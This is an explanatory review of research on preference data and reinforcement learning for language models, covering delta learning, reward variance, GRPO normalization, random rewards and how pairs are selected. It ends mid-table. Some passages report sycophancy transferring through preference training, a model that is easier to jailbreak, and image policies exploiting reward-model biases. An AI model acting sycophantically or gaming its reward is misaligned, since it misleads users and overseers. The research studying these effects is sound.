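Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these tests, so the policy ended well above the model whose responses it learned to prefer. The 6.2-point gain is far too large to be luck, though about a third of it comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, because Geng and colleagues tuned the settings and dataset size, then kept the best of five seeds, though the Tülu team had also picked its best seed. The result held for another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which went from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own original preference data.

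To study the size of the gap, the researchers trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two pairings, the 72B model preferred to the 32B and the 72B preferred to the 14B, left the policy worse than before. In both cases, training lowered the probabilities the policy gave to the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm because both responses were much better than the policy's own, so the policy unlearned good behavior.

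### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and a model is a direction in d-dimensional space. The correct direction is θ*. A model's error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180 degrees, so a model with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees from θ*.

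Two teachers label every input, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels. If θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and the worse teacher, both scaled to length 1, the expected update is

(1/√(2π)) × (θ_c − θ_r)

This is zero when the teachers are identical, as it is for random labels on same-model pairs. Otherwise it always has a component toward θ*, because θ_c is closer to θ* than θ_r is. The rest comes from the teachers' errors, and it can outweigh the useful component only if it reinforces errors the student already makes. This is rare in a space with many dimensions, because randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular there. In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

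The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be too small to be useful. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy. Further training would then lower its accuracy, eventually to about 57%, which is below both teachers. The student can improve much more if the teachers make similar errors, because shared errors cancel in θ_c − θ_r. If their errors point in exactly the same direction, the student can reach about 87%.

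Errors and habits that two models share cancel out when their responses are compared. This is a reason to pair models from one family, which probably have more errors in common. Style matters too, because the policy also learns any habits that differ between the two models.

### Unwanted habits that come with the gap

A stronger model can be worse in some ways. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B model, with average resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1 respectively. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 3B model's responses, Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training it on the original Tülu 3 data instead lowered the score to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused much of the drop.

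*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gives a clearer case by measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3-32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training the Olmo 3 7B model on pairs that always favor Qwen3-32B's response raised its rate from about 12% to 35%, and reversing the labels on the same text lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

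Reading the dataset would not have revealed the problem, because users corrected a fact in only 11 examples and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. The policy picked up the disposition from a slight statistical difference spread across the whole dataset. Imitating the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase, so most of it depended on the contrast with the weaker model.

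### Stronger generators and better samples

Lee and colleagues asked whether the same approach works for reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions to math problems. The small model s1-3B always wrote the rejected solution, and one of six models, ranging from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B, wrote the chosen one. Another language model rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before.

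As the stronger generator improved, the average gap in step coherence widened from 0.96 to 2.08. The policy's mathematics scores hardly changed, but it did better on science and programming, which the training data didn't cover. Lee and colleagues attribute this improvement to the wider sample-level gaps. The design can't isolate that cause, because the chosen solutions came from models of two families and several sizes. The rated gaps were also nearly the same for the top three generators.

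They then looked at sample-level differences within one dataset, in which responses from s1-32B are preferred to those from s1-3B. On hard mathematics, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one quality came within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for choosing pairs, although its top 1,000 pairs overlapped by 87% with those chosen for a sound overall strategy. They report no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so the smaller sets may have worked only because any 5,000 pairs are enough.

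### When the wrong answer wins and the policy still improves

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the generator-level difference by having a single model, Nemotron-4B, write several solutions to each of 3,500 problems. They built four datasets based on which solutions reached the right answer, then trained Nemotron-8B on each.

| Chosen | Rejected | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
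| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

On mathematics, all four versions beat the starting model's score of about 71.1%, even the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones did best, at 73.0%, and preferring one incorrect solution to another did worst, at 71.9%.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labels caused the improvement. At the first step of DPO, swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the update, so if preferring correct solutions helps, preferring incorrect ones should hurt. Labels that picked at random between two correct solutions should have had no expected effect.

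Without the other three datasets, a researcher would have attributed the full 1.9-point gain to the correct labels. The results with correct labels differ from those with any of the alternatives by at most 1.1 points, and part of that difference may be noise.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That could explain a gain from a pair of incorrect solutions if the chosen one contains better reasoning. It is a weaker explanation when an incorrect solution is chosen over a correct one, since wrong answers usually come from worse reasoning.

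Some of the gain may come from how they selected models. They kept the best-performing checkpoint from each training run, while the starting model had only one score. If the scores of five checkpoints varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would be about 0.6 points too high on average. Training may also have had an effect unrelated to the labels. If DPO lowered the probability of both solutions, as in Geng and colleagues' two failed runs, it would move the policy away from Nemotron-4B's way of writing, regardless of which solution the label favored. Similarly, some models have improved under reinforcement learning with random rewards.

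Training on random labels, with checkpoints chosen the same way, would show how much of a gain is unrelated to the preferences. Training on reversed labels alone can't show this, because it also reverses any signal in the preferences. This limitation hardly matters in the experiments on bold sections and sycophancy, because the reversed labels pushed the policy far below where it started.

### Why always preferring the stronger model sometimes fails

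Huang and Goyal got poor results when they always preferred Gemma-2-9B's responses to Mistral-7B's. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They kept the prompts from a judged dataset with responses from many models, but replaced the responses with those of two models from one family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows the average change across seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The middle column averages five such pairs, and the last column uses nine models from several families, again without a judge.

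| Policy | Many models, judged | One pair of models | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

One possible cause is that the weaker model often writes the better response, so the rule reverses many labels. For Huang and Goyal's two models, a reward model disagreed with the rule on about 30% of pairs. But other policies have learned from labels that were just as noisy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues checked rule-based labels on mathematics problems where exactly one of the two responses was right, and only about 66% of the labels were correct. Policies trained on these pairs still improved, by 0.8 to 4.7 points for Qwen3-8B. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, which changed about a fifth of the labels, and the average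 score went from 63.4 to 62.9. A minority of reversed labels weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it, as with random flips.

Perhaps, then, the average gap was too small. This fits Huang and Goyal's result, because the rule produced only half the reward margin that a judge obtained from the same responses. But it doesn't fit the results of Curci and colleagues. One of their pairs was Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. These models differ greatly in ability, yet the pair raised the four policies' scores by only 0.1 points on average.

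Curci and colleagues blame style. If the stronger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, at rate p_c and the weaker model uses it at rate p_r, someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

With rates of 90% and 10%, the guess would be right 90% of the time, no matter how many pairs a developer adds.

Huang and Goyal's models came from different families, so large differences in style are likely. Curci and colleagues also found such differences within families. Using 11 formatting features and ignoring length, a simple classifier perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses to mathematics problems for one pair of models. For another pair, it ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time. During training, policies distinguished chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more often on single-pair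 data than on judged data, yet their benchmark scores improved less. A stylistic shortcut would produce this pattern, but a wider gap in quality would also make the responses easier to tell apart.

Length, the most obvious shortcut, doesn't explain the ranking of the pairs. The most successful pair, OLMo 2 32B preferred to 1B, produced an average gain of about 1 point, and its chosen response was longer only 44% of the time. But the Gemma pair, whose chosen response was longer 87% of the time, did better than either Qwen3 pair, whose chosen response was longer about 82% of the time.

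Using nine models indirectly tested the style explanation, since a habit that marks the chosen response in one pair may mark the rejected response in the next. Three of the four policies did better with nine models than with one pair, but the improvement came almost entirely from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.1 points with nine models and 0.2 with one pair. Curci and colleagues had also used IFEval to help decide which of the nine models counted as stronger, so the chosen responses came from models that did well on it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from pooling. Qwen3-8B averaged 74.9 on reasoning tests when trained on three pairs of models together, compared with 75.1 when the three pairs were used separately.

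None of this explains why Geng and colleagues matched a judged dataset and Curci and colleagues did not. Most of the policies Curci and colleagues trained were finished chat models, which have less to gain, but OLMo2-1B-SFT was not, and its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points with the judged data and fell by 0.14 with single pairs. The pairs also differed between the studies. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the length difference did not push the policy to write more. *Olmo 3* notes that larger models write longer responses, and it limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat data.

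Training settings can matter as much as the data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first became less accurate after DPO on pairs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B responses. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a balancing mechanism was still spreading tokens evenly among them during DPO. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off. Training on the same kind of pairs with the mechanism off made the model more helpful without harming its reasoning.

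Curci and colleagues searched for better settings, and extended their search after finding that single-pair data needed lower learning rates than judged data. Training their policies on Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 responses would show whether the choice of models or the policy made the difference.

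## What happens when reinforcement learning ranks samples from one model?

A DPO dataset can include responses from many models, but in standard reinforcement learning the reward model scores only responses from the policy being trained. The reward model is therefore useful only if it can distinguish between samples from the same model.

### Why benchmark accuracy can mislead

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of responses from many models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts and responses from 20 models. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

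They then checked whether a high benchmark score predicts good results in use. In one test, Tülu-3-8B-SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it rated highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

In another experiment, they used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level. But some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. These had either started from a different model than the policy (Llama Instruct rather than Tülu) or learned from preference data with different prompts from those used in PPO. Starting from a different model lowered the results more,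 and a weaker KL penalty didn't fix it.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference between on-policy and off-policy data. But the picking test also used samples from one model, and the benchmark predicted its results well. Ranking a fixed set of the policy's samples must therefore be easier than guiding its training. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike the early ones. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, while picking a favorite depends only on their order.

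### Accurate scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy gives response A with probability p and response B otherwise. If training raises the log-odds of A slightly, the expected reward changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

A reward model counts as accurate if the last bracket has the right sign, whatever its size. With p = 0.5, a score difference of 1 gives a rate of 0.25, and a difference of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both rankings are correct, but the policy learns a hundred times more slowly from the second.

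Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared reward margin between two independent samples:

Var[r(Y)] = ½ E[(r(Y1) − r(Y2))²]

The time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds even for a perfectly accurate reward model.

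To test this, the researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the policy, a small model (Pythia-2.8B). ArmoRM stood in for the true reward and labeled all the pairs. The researchers also made an artificial reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale because multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance.

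| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would rank the first and third reward models in the wrong order for this policy. The third beats guessing by 26 points on UltraFeedback but by less than 9 on the policy's own samples.

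The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward under a learned model leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy still matters.

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative. These figures come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues note that the correlation with accuracy is negative only when the artificial one is included.

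Large differences in score between samples don't help if the reward model ranks the samples wrongly. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

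### Which scoring errors do harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on what the policy is likely to write. In a simplified model, training changes the log-odds of each response in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Take a policy that writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a poor one otherwise.

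| Response | Probability | True reward | Push from the true reward | Push if the mediocre response scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.5 | +0.102 | −0.003 |
| Poor | 69% | 0 | −0.110 | −0.007 |

With correct scores, the mediocre response's push is 12 times as strong as the excellent one's because the policy generates it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre response too low helps here, because then only the excellent response gains probability.

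If a poor response gets the wrong score but still falls below the policy's average, training generally won't make it more likely. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, and a cross-model benchmark may contain many such responses. Errors are harmful when they overrate poor responses enough that training makes those responses more likely. These errors can slow learning even if the policy never ends up exploiting them.

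The guarantee about rare responses holds only for those whose initial probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. A policy can reach responses that were once improbable, as when the robot arm learned to spin at speeds absent from its training data.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to weight ranking errors by how much harm they were expected to do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

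### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO handles the problem of closely spaced scores by rescaling them for each prompt. The policy first samples a group of responses, often eight, and a reward model or an answer checker scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from every score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

The result, A_i, is called the advantage of response i. Training then raises the probability of every token in responses with positive advantages and lowers it in responses with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and training often includes a KL penalty too.

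The table compares a group of near-ties with a group whose scores differ widely.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, near-ties | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Advantages | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | |
| Scores, wide differences | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.283 |
| Advantages | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | |

The two groups have identical advantages, though the score differences in the second are 40 times as large. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal. The size of the reward margin then has no effect on GRPO's update, as in DPO's first step.

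Dividing by the standard deviation helps if the reward model is accurate but gives scores that are close together, as in Razin and colleagues' artificial example. However, it enlarges small accidental differences in the same way as small real ones.

### Evidence that the division amplifies noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as true quality plus noise, r_i = f_i + ε_i. If the noise has variance τ², the share of a group's variance that comes from noise is about

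τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.28, noise makes up about 0.1% of the variance. In a group where true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.01, noise makes up half, and in a group of equally good responses, it makes up all of it. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation gives all three groups the same total variance, so the group that is pure noise influences the policy as much as the most informative one.

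As with preference labels, only random errors tend to cancel over many groups. A consistent error, such as a reward model adding 0.01 to the score of longer responses, can determine the order of near-ties, and the division then gives that error full weight.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with and without the division. Removing it raised the AlpacaEval score from 48.7 to 52.6 and the score on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1. The responses also became slightly more varied. With two other reward formulas that added a bonus for variety, removing the division improved nine of ten measures. This fits the noise explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, much as changing the learning rate would.

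In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave nearly identical scores to images generated from one prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores produces large advantages, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". The paper shows that the size of the update is proportional to 1/sd(r). As training went on, scores kept rising while images became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. The division was probably amplifying each reward model's consistent bias, because random noise would not push every image in the same direction.

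Their solution is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This spreads out the rewards, but the problem remains for true ties. If a judge puts four equally good images in an arbitrary order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the top image still gets an advantage of 1.34. The method depends on the judge being more reliable when it compares images than when it scores them one at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that it is, and report better images with less exploitation of the reward.

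Noise can also come from the choice of which human answer to reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads. Each request had 5.3 replies on average, but the standard method rewarded a list of films only for matching one reply, drawn at random. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons, all the lists got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them.

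They instead rewarded any film that at least one person had suggested. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, this took 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the score the old method had after 2,000. When they trained both methods until neither improved further, the old one mostly caught up, so the noise had slowed training but had little effect on the final score. This experiment kept the division, so it shows the effect of noisy rewards, not of the division.

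A variant in the same study shows the effect of the division. Suppose the reward for a film is the fraction of people who suggested it, and one list in a group names a film suggested by one person out of 40. If no other list in the group scores, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had suggested the film. With this reward, one Llama model's training became unstable, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. The same kind of reward worked with a Qwen model once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, so the instability isn't inevitable.

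### When the division does no harm

When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, there are no tiny differences in reward for division by the standard deviation to magnify. If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, the standard deviation is at least 0.33 (when one answer differs from the other seven) and at most 0.50 (when four are correct), so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the division made little difference on mathematics problems with such rewards.

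This assumes the checker is right. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

The group mean is also an estimate from a few samples. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that only groups with both correct and wrong answers affect training. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, groups of eight that contain both have an average success rate of about 18%, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Before the division, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.90, mostly because it raises the mean it is compared with. The division doesn't correct this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors average out to zero over all groups, so the bias applies only to the groups that training uses.

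### How random rewards can raise a score

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards are random and so contain no information to amplify. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

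Their explanation begins with clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current value in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, because that would be 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. A token with a probability of 1% can reach either limit. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

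Reinforcement learning that ranks samples from one model strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short program in its reasoning, without running it. Random rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that accuracy rose along with code use during training. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from random rewards, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the lack of a habit that was both common and useful.

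Some of the gain probably came from changes other than the increase in code use. The share of answers with code rose by at most 35 percentage points. If accuracy didn't change for answers with code or for answers without it, this increase could explain the whole gain only if answers with code were correct at least 61 percentage points more often than the others.

One possible explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems produced steady improvement only with correct rewards.

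Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. It makes the policy more deterministic, but they found this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't explain. They suggest that strong models benefit because they write few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. This explains why random rewards would do such models little harm, but it explains less clearly why they would help.

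In a more recent experiment, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterward, when training had moved to more selective data. Both checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination, and were tested on synthetic arithmetic problems.

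| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses. The number of wrong answers that happened to get a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so Chen, Li and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference. In one run, the later checkpoint reached 80% by training on responses from a model that was right only 2.5% of the time. The later checkpoint must already have been able to solve most of the problems, though not reliably.

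Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later checkpoint on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a math problem but replaced the question with random tokens. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to have brought out the model's way of doing mathematics, and random updates sometimes made it more reliable.

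The best runs show what a model can reach with random rewards, but picking them out requires the correct answers. The average gains are much smaller, and may be partly because a model that starts at 13.5% has more room to rise than to fall.

The effect therefore depends on more than the model family. The two OLMo checkpoints came from the same training run, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. The reported gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

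*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO without the division and included a control run with random rewards. Random rewards raised the model's MATH500 accuracy by 0.65 points, which was within the noise. Rewards from the paper's judge model raised it by 4.65 points, from 72.2% to 76.8%, and rewards based on the correct answers raised it to 76.9%.

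## How can preference data be made to carry more signal?

Preference data has three sources of noise: the model samples its responses randomly, a labeler might choose differently on another day, and a reward model makes errors when it scores responses. Most methods for improving the data reduce only one source, and some increase another.

### How selection can manufacture a margin

The most common method samples N responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best-scoring response with the worst. This avoids many near-ties and needs no human labels. But a response can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

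A large margin between the best and worst responses can be pure scoring noise. If five responses are equally good and each score contains a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s, the highest score will exceed the lowest by 2.33s on average. The scores of two responses picked at random would differ by more than 2.77s only one time in twenty. For the highest and lowest of the five, the equivalent threshold is 3.86s.

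If the responses do differ, with a standard deviation of f in true quality, the share of the average gap that is real is

f² / (f² + s²)

When f equals s, half of the score gap is real, as in the earlier example of keeping the top scorer. In this model, that share doesn't depend on N, the number of responses sampled. Sampling 200 responses instead of five widens the average score gap from 2.33 to 5.49 standard deviations, and the true gap grows in proportion.

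Scoring the selected pair again with the same reward model won't reveal the error, since the same text normally gets the same score. A second reward model with independent errors would give an unbiased margin. But if both models overrate long answers, their errors aren't independent, and the second score will repeat the error.

### Which response to reject

Sampling more responses per prompt does not always improve the trained model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from each of four models, paired the best with the worst, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. AlpacaEval scores mostly fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew.

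They then picked seven responses from each set of 200: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each model, they trained one policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for the policies whose chosen response was always the best of the 200. "Base" models had been trained only on example conversations, while "Instruct" models were finished chat models.

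| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| One below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| One above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Two above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

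Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should lie two standard deviations below the mean. That choice scores best in every column of their results table, but for Llama Instruct it beats using an average response by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. The evidence against the two extremes is clearer. The model learns little from a rejected response almost as good as the chosen one, and the very worst response is also a poor choice.

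Normally distributed scoring noise can't explain why using the worst response as the rejected one works badly, since the true gap should still be widest in those pairs. Xiao and colleagues found that those pairs gave the lowest training loss, and they suspect overfitting. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 responses is often broken in some obvious way, and learning to avoid it doesn't correct the policy's ordinary mistakes. Huang and Goyal also got better results from pairs with somewhat smaller margins when they re-paired responses by DCRM.

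For practical use, the researchers recommend pairing the best of N responses with the worst of five. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. Reaching an average of two would take about 27 samples. The method probably works because the exact position of the worse response matters little.

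With this recipe, scores generally rose as N increased, but the gains were small relative to the extra sampling. On Llama Instruct, 400 samples per prompt gave a score of 49.1, compared with a published 48.2 for ordinary best-and-worst pairs from five samples, a gain of less than one point for 80 times as much sampling. Best-and-worst pairs from 400 samples scored 42.0. The recipe reduces the number of accidental near-ties but does not correct errors in the reward model.

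### Giving one model opposite instructions

A developer can also generate the two responses from opposite instructions, so that the instructions determine the label and no judge has to find the difference. Asking one model for a varied set of answers, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did, also makes the responses differ, but a labeler still has to choose among them.

In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a model continued the same conversation twice, with a short hint before each reply. For example, one hint asked for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. The reply to the first hint was always labeled as the chosen response. The researchers trained a preference model on these pairs, then used it to train LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning.

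The RLCD researchers compared using opposite hints with sampling twice from the same prompt and having the model that wrote the responses judge them. In one such same-prompt pair, both replies helped the user smear someone, yet the judge preferred one by a wider margin than in most pairs. In a second comparison, the researchers kept the responses to the opposite hints but had the judge relabel them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the original RLCD labels.

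| Task | Against two ordinary samples, 7B writer | Same, 30B writer | Against relabeled RLCD pairs, 7B writer | Same, 30B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The relabeling test is more informative because the text stayed the same and only the labels changed. The small model was a bad judge, so labels based on the hints were much better than its own. The larger model judged well enough to remove most of that advantage. RLCD therefore mainly reduces labeling noise, and it matters most when no good judge is available. At 30B, human raters judged RLCD more favorably than GPT-4 did, rating it equal or slightly better on every task.

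RLCD takes little work beyond writing the hints, but the policy learns every difference the hints cause, including unwanted ones. One of the length-biased reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied was trained on RLCD data. Yang and colleagues recommend making the two hints almost identical in wording to limit unwanted differences. They also acknowledge that the method gives up borderline examples in exchange for cleaner labels. A model trained on obvious contrasts may learn little about replies that are only slightly harmful.

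### Revising a response instead of writing another

Revision keeps most of a response and changes only what needs improving. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call their version CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a response, GPT-4-turbo revises it, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, Llama counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the number but also added unrequested praise for Paris as a culinary capital.

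The table compares CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. It shows how much each changed Llama's accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints. The experiments used DPO and another loss called APO-zero. DPO can make both responses less likely, whereas APO-zero explicitly makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

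| Chosen and rejected responses | Characters changed | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
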